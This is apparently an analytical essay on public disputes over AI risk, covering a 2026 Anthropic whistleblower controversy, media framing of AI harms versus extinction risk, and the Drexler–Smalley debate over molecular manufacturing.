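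Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded favourably. Amodei also said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men had never disagreed about the facts but had drawn opposite conclusions from them, since Amodei intended to keep building.

Sacks responded with both a policy argument and an attack on Coxon's motives. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said, "I think this is becoming a panic," and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". That could mean that Coxon sought advice and prepared for publicity, which may be true but would not make him insincere. It could also mean that he acted for money, but Kanchwala (2026) reported evidence against this in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit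 Before Equity Vested*. Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested.

President Trump went further in posts on 14 September, calling fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and comparing them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Stan, 2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Trump's allies could not use both his argument and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against the same rule, because a rule that would bankrupt the leading companies would not protect them from competitors.

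The attack then shifted from the companies to effective altruism. In mid-September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which presents a disagreement about technical risk as one about loyalty to the country. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous". The movement is an easy target because, in a 2024 survey Forlini cites, effective altruists were mostly left-leaning, white and male, with an average age of 32.

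In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) report on a memo they obtained, which circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. A political adviser to Trump who does not work there wrote it. He claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp refer to effective altruists' interest in animal welfare. He named Amodei among the network's builders and called Amodei's family ties to the network "the Anthropic knot". He also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting Amodei to them.

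The memo's claim that Amodei founded effective altruism is false. Forlini traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill in 2009. The family ties the memo cites are real, though. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, and later joined Anthropic.

Anthropic had been distancing itself from the movement since before the memo. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not a member. These replies concern a label, so they are compatible with close ties to people in the movement, and they don't defend the researchers who still use the name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published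 in November, Dario Amodei (2026) also rejected the idea of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the danger depends on how people build and govern it. This position separates him from the most pessimistic members of the safety camp and lets him keep arguing for regulation.

### Johnston's study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, who studied the backlash, founded The Midas Project and is one of the people OpenAI subpoenaed. Landymore quotes him on how frightening it was to learn that such a valuable company had his address and questions for him. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he discussed using the watchdog methods of animal rights campaigners against AI companies. He is a participant in this dispute, so how he studied the backlash deserves a close look.

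Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and find dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine predated Coxon's resignation but increased sharply after it. Johnston traced much of the activity to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political groups such as Leading the Future. He also found critics without known industry ties, including some on the left.

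These findings show that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the attacks. They cannot by themselves prove coordination, since Johnston chose the accounts because they had pushed the message. To know whether industry ties were unusually common among them, he would need to compare them with other accounts that discussed Coxon, including those that defended him. People who work in AI and politics post a lot about AI policy, so many accounts on any side would have such ties. The timing is also weak evidence, because everyone was reacting to the same event.

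Matching scripts, payments or instructions would be stronger evidence of planning. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, January 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The memo that Axios obtained is better evidence of planning than the posts, but it began circulating about two weeks after the first wave of attacks, so it cannot explain how they started. The same standard applies to Sacks's charge. Several Anthropic researchers supported Coxon within days, but they could have planned this or simply been colleagues responding to the same news.

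### The money behind the safety camp

Johnston agrees that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. The critics have a good deal of evidence. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was funding a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

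A few of the donors who pay for warnings about AI have also invested in Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's companies later invested about $500 million while his foundation funded AI safety research.

This supports demanding that safety groups disclose their donors and that officials also seek advice elsewhere. It does not support the idea of a single plan to enrich Anthropic, because FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of Tallinn's shares. The money also did not create the fear, since Yudkowsky and others had discussed it for years before Anthropic existed.

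### Whether the attacks worked

Public concern about AI persisted. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and judges that hostility to AI grew after the administration's campaign began. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had in the previous year.

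Neither result isolates the effect of the attacks, because Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and the administration's replies all reached the public within about a week. Concern might have risen further without the attacks, or the attacks might have brought the warnings to more people. Many Americans also had reasons to dislike the industry that were unrelated to extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices.

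The attackers may also have wanted to influence politicians, which these polls don't measure. The memo's author wrote with Trump in mind, and Johnston thinks the campaign was gaining ground with politicians even as public concern grew. That concern doesn't show whether the campaign damaged the safety camp's credibility, because a voter could come to distrust Amodei and still think that AI is dangerous. To find out, pollsters would need to have asked the same people before and after September whether they trusted Anthropic, effective altruists and independent researchers, and compared Republicans with Democrats.

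## How the media frame the dispute, and whether one risk crowds out another

Most people learn about the three camps from journalists, podcasters and other people's posts. Each of these frames the dispute by choosing a problem and usually a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy as well. Six frames recur:

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | AI could escape human control and kill everyone | Companies compete to build systems nobody can control | They are gambling with other people's lives | Slow or stop development |
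| **Present harm** | AI already discriminates, spies and misleads | Careless or greedy use, on top of older inequalities | The least powerful people pay the price | Regulate, compensate victims, refuse harmful systems |
| **Progress** | Disease and poverty continue | Fear and regulation hold technology back | Delay costs lives | Let people build |
| **Race with China** | China may overtake the United States | Chinese ambition and American hesitation | Democracies ought to lead | Build faster and restrict chip exports |
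| **Corporate power** | A few companies decide for everyone | They own the money, data and computers | Nobody elected them | Antitrust action and public oversight |
| **Conflict between tribes** | The experts are at war | Ideology, money and personal rivalry | Both sides are extreme | Often none |

The first three frames resemble the camps' own accounts of themselves. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto from each camp: *The Problem* from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. They asked who wins and who loses in each imagined future. In *The Problem*, a superintelligence with the wrong goals defeats everyone, including its makers. In Andreessen's manifesto, entrepreneurs lead and markets spread the gains. DAIR wants technology to serve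 marginalised communities and defends refusing harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives present AI's path as fixed, which leaves little room for ordinary regulation that governments can adjust as they learn. Their evidence only partly supports this, since Yudkowsky's institute asks for an "off switch" and DAIR insists that people can reshape or reject AI.

The race frame was common before ChatGPT. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that by 2020 news articles used a competition frame about as often as the three other frames it tracked combined. It suggested that foreign policy specialists had hardened their language between 2012 and 2015 and that outlets for general readers had followed.

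According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Bostrom had discussed sudden arrival and lasting dominance in *Superintelligence* as reasons for caution, but officials in Washington took them as reasons to hurry and to limit China's access to chips. The Chinese government prefers to frame AI as a matter for international cooperation, and it published a plan calling for this in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published one for American supremacy in AI. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu treats both plans as bids for legitimacy.

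The conflict frame suits reporters because they can describe a fight without saying who is right. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling over AI, often with comparisons to nuclear weapons or climate change. They treated the outcome of the struggle as open but the arrival of AI as inevitable. Magalhães argues that this sense of inevitability served the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who resist AI.

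Experts had developed several of these frames before most journalists took an interest. The title of Hendrik Schopmans's 2022 paper on experts' frames, *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*, gives the two ends of the range. In *The global governance of … what exactly?*, Schopmans (2026) argues that experts helped define the problem they advised governments on, as computer scientists, civil society groups and others competed over what "AI" was as a thing to govern. A government thinking of scoring software will write different rules from one thinking of a superintelligence.

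Until 2023, experts debated AI's present harms more than the risk of extinction. Shaping AI (2023), a British research project, found that controversies among English-speaking experts from 2012 to 2022 were about machine bias, misinformation, exploited workers, data taken without consent, and the environmental cost of large models. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, credits Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, with popularising between 2014 and 2018 the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton later gave the same warning a specialist's authority.

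### How often the risks appear in the news

Extinction takes up a small part of the news coverage of AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language online news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise the negative effects, which appeared in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

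About half of the articles (50.6 per cent) mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception. About a third (32.9 per cent) mentioned legal risks and risks to rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. An article could count in more than one category.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o often chose a different category from the human coders, so the researchers reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the cases. Their software also could not read most articles behind paywalls, and counting articles gives a short item the same weight as a front-page story. Even so, the 7 per cent figure would have to be far too low for extinction to have dominated the news.

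*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, examines political leanings in news coverage from six countries over the same period. This time GPT-4o agreed well with the human coders. Among 7,893 American articles, outlets on the right mentioned discrimination and toxic content, the ethics camp's subject, more often than outlets on the left (36.1 per cent of articles against 24.9 per cent). But the two sides had different problems in mind. Outlets on the right complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error.

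Similarly, the left's stories about unsafe AI systems covered chatbots with weak guardrails, while the right's more often covered machines wiping out humanity or escaping control. In the 27-country study, too, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from the right and 6.8 per cent of those from the left. Both samples end in October 2024, almost two years before President Trump called such fears a hoax, so the pattern may have changed since.

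The tone of coverage varies by country and year. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021, of which 86 per cent were positive. Most AI headlines worldwide are neutral, and more are negative than positive, according to research cited in *The guarded engagement loop*. In rich countries about 24 per cent are negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American news, whereas *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes a move from concern to optimism after the launch of ChatGPT. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian stories have far outweighed utopian ones. It relies partly on British headlines from early 2023, and its claim would not have been true of German newspapers a few years earlier.

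### Who gets quoted

Journalists covering AI rely heavily on people who work for technology companies. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60 per cent of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

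Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a stronger tilt in *The New York Times* between January and March 2024. Of the people it quoted on AI, 67 per cent worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5 per cent of the people it mentioned came from civil society organisations. Articles described industry insiders as "AI experts" but a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert", and they tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever those people had argued. Calling the professor "outside" is a small act of boundary-work, though the journalist may not have intended it.

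These figures suggest that readers heard little from the advocacy groups through which much of the ethics camp works. They do not show which camp had the advantage, because an Anthropic researcher who fears extinction and an executive who wants less regulation both count as industry.

Journalists who look for one speaker on each side can also misrepresent what experts worry about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8 per cent, while 23.5 per cent picked concentrated power and 22.1 per cent picked disinformation. Two opposing speakers could not represent answers this scattered, although the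 2030 cutoff may have hidden fears about later years.

Experts do divide into two groups on the narrower question of whether AI will escape human control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a survey of AI experts by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which one group saw AI as a controllable tool and another saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI and the guests' reasons for them, and two people checked a sample covering thirty speakers. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs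 on existential risk, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships.

The podcast's guests seldom disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Reporters who present such a dispute as optimists against pessimists leave out these two questions, which new evidence could help settle.

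### The distraction argument

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recalls. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. People in the ethics camp make this argument most often, but it also appeals to companies. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems.

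The distraction argument holds that attention to existential risk leaves present harms with less attention or fewer resources than they would otherwise have had. The argument could therefore be right even if present harms receive more money every year. Concern about existential risk could divert at least four things: the public's attention, politicians' attention, money, and researchers' time. Evidence that one is diverted doesn't show that the others are. For example, voters might worry about both kinds of risk at once, while a minister with little time has to choose between them.

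The fact that attention is limited does not prove that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. That concern might instead take attention from football or climate change, or make people more interested in everything to do with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and questions the causal steps. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and also explains why more people began to fear extinction. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they were abstract, dealt only with systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly played down present harms.

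The distraction argument also relies on a hidden premise about value, so it cannot replace an argument about how large the risk is. Suppose that warnings of extinction did divert a tenth of the money from work on bias. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might think this a good use of the money, while someone who puts it near zero would call it a waste.

### An experimental test

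The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them later to fit the results.

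The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

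Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

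The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. The drop may have been due to chance, but it is a reason not to describe the effect as exactly zero.

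The experiments have limits that matter for the wider argument:

- **Exposure:** participants read a few headlines once, whereas real coverage lasts for months and competes with other news.
- **Ratings:** a person can give every risk a high score, but cannot give every risk an hour of attention.
- **Comparison:** the control group read nothing about AI, so some of the differences may come from reading about AI at all.
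- **People:** the study measured the opinions of individuals, and no legislators, editors or foundation officers making real decisions.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that extinction captures the public's attention. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find extinction hard to connect with their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. Their study predates Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, whose enormous audience suggests that extinction can hold people's attention at least for a while.

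### Searches, policy and money after 2023

The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, both published in spring 2023, allow a rough test of whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from other AI concerns. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards than in the months between the release of ChatGPT and the letters. Searches for the AI Now Institute also rose, while those for Emily Bender hardly changed. After adjusting for general interest in AI, searches for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise with searches about existential risk, while searches about copyright tended to fall. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring than before it. ChatGPT was drawing people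 to every subject connected with AI, so none of this proves that the warnings helped.

The political evidence differs between countries. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered present harms as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. In Britain, Cheung (2025) found in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that framing AI as a threat to humanity changed how the government approached it. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This is a reasonable way to plan a summit, but the government still gave its most prominent AI event mainly to one set of risks.

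Donors kept funding the ethics camp. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. That November ten American foundations announced that they intended to spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms. The grants and the announcement are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction, or what other donors did.

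Researchers' time is a separate matter, which depends on the shares of papers and jobs that each subject receives.

### The ethics camp's reply

People who make the distraction argument can accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments, because their complaint is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

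A harm can drop off an agenda even if nobody has stopped caring about it. Officials who think of AI risk as the behaviour of future models will invite the people who build those models, who are likely to propose technical tests. The people who study wrongful arrests are then no longer invited. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, holds a moderate version of this view. It says it takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that giving "superintelligence" outsized attention weakens AI governance and obscures who is responsible for AI.

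Cheung's findings and the programme at Bletchley Park support this reply, while Biden's order counts against it. The British institute's later move away from work on bias looks like one risk crowding out another, but the political turn against "safety" in early 2025 explains it at least as well as fear of extinction does. Records of who testified at hearings, and of how officials divided their time before and after 2023, would test the reply much better than another public survey.

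### Labels and trust in the speaker

Researchers know less about how frames affect trust in the person who uses them. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages rather than the people delivering them. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of long-term studies in which the effects of news frames on opinion lasted beyond the first exposure. But a reader might come to fear AI from an article and still distrust the person it quotes.

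In research on other scientific subjects, audiences usually trust a source no less when it admits gaps in knowledge or gives a margin of error. They tend to lose trust when experts openly disagree, especially if the quarrel is heated. If the same is true of AI, the conflict frame could damage both the safety camp and the ethics camp, whichever wins the argument. Accelerationists, who already tell the public to distrust experts, would have less to lose.

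Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions on Fridman's podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. They suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length.

People sometimes still trust a speaker who uses a label that insults them. When Hoes announced her results on social media, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the finding. The post argued that any bias Hoes had would have run against the result she reported.

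## Nanotechnology: how molecular manufacturing was ruled out of the field

The AI dispute has been public for only a few years, so its long-term effect on research is hard to see. An earlier dispute over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is old enough for its effects to be visible. Between 2000 and 2006, leading chemists, research managers and business lobbyists in the United States pushed out molecular manufacturing, the vision that had made nanotechnology famous, along with its author, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, in what Gieryn would call an expulsion.

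### Drexler's vision and the money that followed

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything with atomic precision, including copies of themselves. According to Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), Drexler expected assemblers to end pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system. He also warned that replicating assemblers could spread out of control and consume all life on Earth, a scenario known as "gray goo". Drexler thought society could manage the danger if it prepared, and he co-founded the Foresight Institute to help it prepare.

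A Japanese engineer had apparently coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, but Drexler's book introduced it to the public. Other scientists soon adopted it. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted 378 scientific publications with the prefix "nano" in their titles in 1990, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. They attribute the growth partly to better instruments and partly to scientists relabelling existing work to attract grants. The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with $270 million, and by 2004 it was spending $961 million a year. Since "nanotechnology" now covered many kinds of small-scale chemistry, physics and materials science, Drexler started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

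Few people outside the field worried about gray goo until April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots differed from earlier dangerous technologies because they could copy themselves. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research, which he called "relinquishment". Joy had helped design much of the world's computing infrastructure, so nobody could easily dismiss him as a Luddite. Mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003, though the launch of the government's initiative also contributed.

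Joy's essay was awkward for the initiative's leaders, whose own brochure had promised "unprecedented control over the material world". Some advocates of nanotechnology replied that self-replicating nanobots were impossible, and others that nobody could stop the research anyway. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect, though they admit this is speculation, that advocates made the first reply so forcefully because of what Joy's argument implied. If runaway replicators were possible, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, and most scientists found that unthinkable.

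### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering buckyballs, which are hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley had once been friendly with Drexler's circle. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his own work in nanotechnology, and in 1997 he gave the keynote speech at a Foresight Institute conference. Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, interviewed him there, and Smalley already had two objections to a robot that builds things atom by atom:

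- **Fat fingers:** when a chemist adds an atom to a structure, 10 or 20 nearby atoms also take part in the reaction, and each can move in three directions. The robot would have to control as many as 60 kinds of movement at once. Its fingers would themselves consist of atoms, so they would be too big for the job.
- **Sticky fingers:** the atoms in a finger would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the robot could not let go.

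In 1997 Smalley thought that a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip might overcome these problems. "Then I think you can do it," he told Pescovitz, though he doubted that such machines would bring endless abundance. By September 2001 he had hardened his position. The standfirst of his *Scientific American* article "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" said that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. The timing of this change, after Joy's essay, fits Bennett and Sarewitz's suspicion. But Smalley had raised both objections more than two years before the essay, so he did not invent them to protect the initiative's budget.

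Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published it on 1 December that year with three further letters between him and Smalley. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no "Smalley fingers". They would hold a whole reactive molecule and press it against the right spot on the object being built. Its atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else would need to hold them in place.

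The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites quantum chemistry calculations by Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle in which a tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, where the atom forms new bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, breaking one of its bonds with the atom, and pulls away, breaking the other and leaving the atom on the surface. If the calculations are right, a machine can release a "sticky" atom by first attaching it firmly to something else.

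Smalley agreed that a machine with tools like enzymes could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work only in water, where nobody could make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and mechanical arms instead of enzymes, and would keep molecules apart until they should react. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry works. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He expected the list of reactions that a mechanical arm could perform reliably to be "very, very short".

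Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute cites research from 1984 showing that many also work in organic solvents, and notes that some act on vapours without any liquid. That is still far from a machine that can build diamond, and further from one that can build a laptop. Drexler had a good answer to the argument about fingers, but he had not shown that enough reactions would work in sequence, with few enough errors, to run a factory. Most of his evidence came from calculations. Experimenters had achieved only single steps, as in 1999, when Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell used a microscope tip to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. Smalley's "never" and Drexler's confidence that the physical principles were "sound" both went further than the evidence.

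### How a magazine staged the debate

In the letters, Drexler and Smalley also competed for credibility. Drexler presented himself as the heir of the physicist Richard Feynman, who had imagined tiny factories in 1959, and called Smalley's argument a "straw man". He cited two decades of publications and warned that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Smalley wrote that Drexler lived in a "pretend world". He had recently judged essays by schoolchildren in Houston and found that nearly half of the 30 best assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most of those students were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help reassure them.

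Baum wrote in the introduction that Smalley's objections went "beyond the scientific", because Smalley believed that talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute pointed out that the government's initiative funded Smalley's research, but the institute itself depended on people taking Drexler's vision seriously. It dismissed opponents as an "old guard" and scientific evidence against molecular manufacturing as "a chemists' urban legend".

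The magazine's editors also shaped the contest between Drexler and Smalley. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) uses the dispute to introduce the term "para-scientific media" for publications that sit between scientific journals and the general press. These publications depend on close ties to formal scientific publishing but also want readers with other expertise. Kaplan and Radin argue that Drexler and Smalley drew boundaries around nanotechnology in *Chemical & Engineering News*, while the people who ran such publications used the two men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing views. The controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and scientists' research agendas.

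The presentation of the feature supports their reading. The editors called it a "Point-Counterpoint", printed photographs of the two men, and asked whether assemblers were "physically possible". That yes-or-no question left little room for the view that some mechanical chemistry would work but nobody could tell how much. Smalley had been closer to that view in 1997. According to Kaplan and Radin, who could speak for nanotechnology affected funding, legislation and citizens' support, so the polarised debate had consequences beyond the magazine.

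### A change of wording in Congress

The United States enacted a nanotechnology law two days after the magazine published the letters. Lawmakers had already removed the study that Drexler's supporters wanted. The bill that reached the House floor in May, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), included a "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". The National Academy of Sciences would have reviewed the technical barriers and tried to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the academy would have estimated when it might become commercial and recommended a research agenda.

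The final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) replaced the proposed study of molecular manufacturing with a study of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, which chemists already used, random motion from heat brings molecules together, and the combinations that bind firmly tend to last. In molecular manufacturing, machines would put the molecules in place. The final text also dropped the timetable and the research agenda, which Drexler's supporters could have used to ask for funding.

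Business lobbyists took credit for raising the objection. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance said in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image* (2004) that the alliance's leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House study was a problem. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies likely to have a market within about 15 years. Tinker asked what anyone would learn by spending the $5 million then under discussion on work that nobody had done yet. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes his colleague Mark Modzelewski as saying that neither "the legitimate scientific community" nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

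Members of Congress were more interested than Modzelewski suggested. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that nearly three hours of debate in the House centred on possible effects on society. The final law still ordered a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, including the question of self-replicating machines and their release into nature. It also required officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", a clause that Bennett and Sarewitz traced to the concerns of a single representative. The law thus acknowledged the dangers of Drexler's machines but no longer called for a study of whether anyone could build them.

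The lobbyists' argument had some merit, because governments cannot study every speculative technology and a short timetable is a reasonable test for a programme meant to help industry. But a feasibility study was the obvious way to find out whether Drexler or Smalley was right, and it would have cost very little compared with the initiative's annual budget.

### What the National Research Council concluded

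The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, looked at molecular manufacturing anyway. *A Matter of Size* (2006), its first review under the law, found self-assembly feasible for making simple materials and devices. According to the extract in the Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, nobody had shown experimentally that it could make more complex ones.

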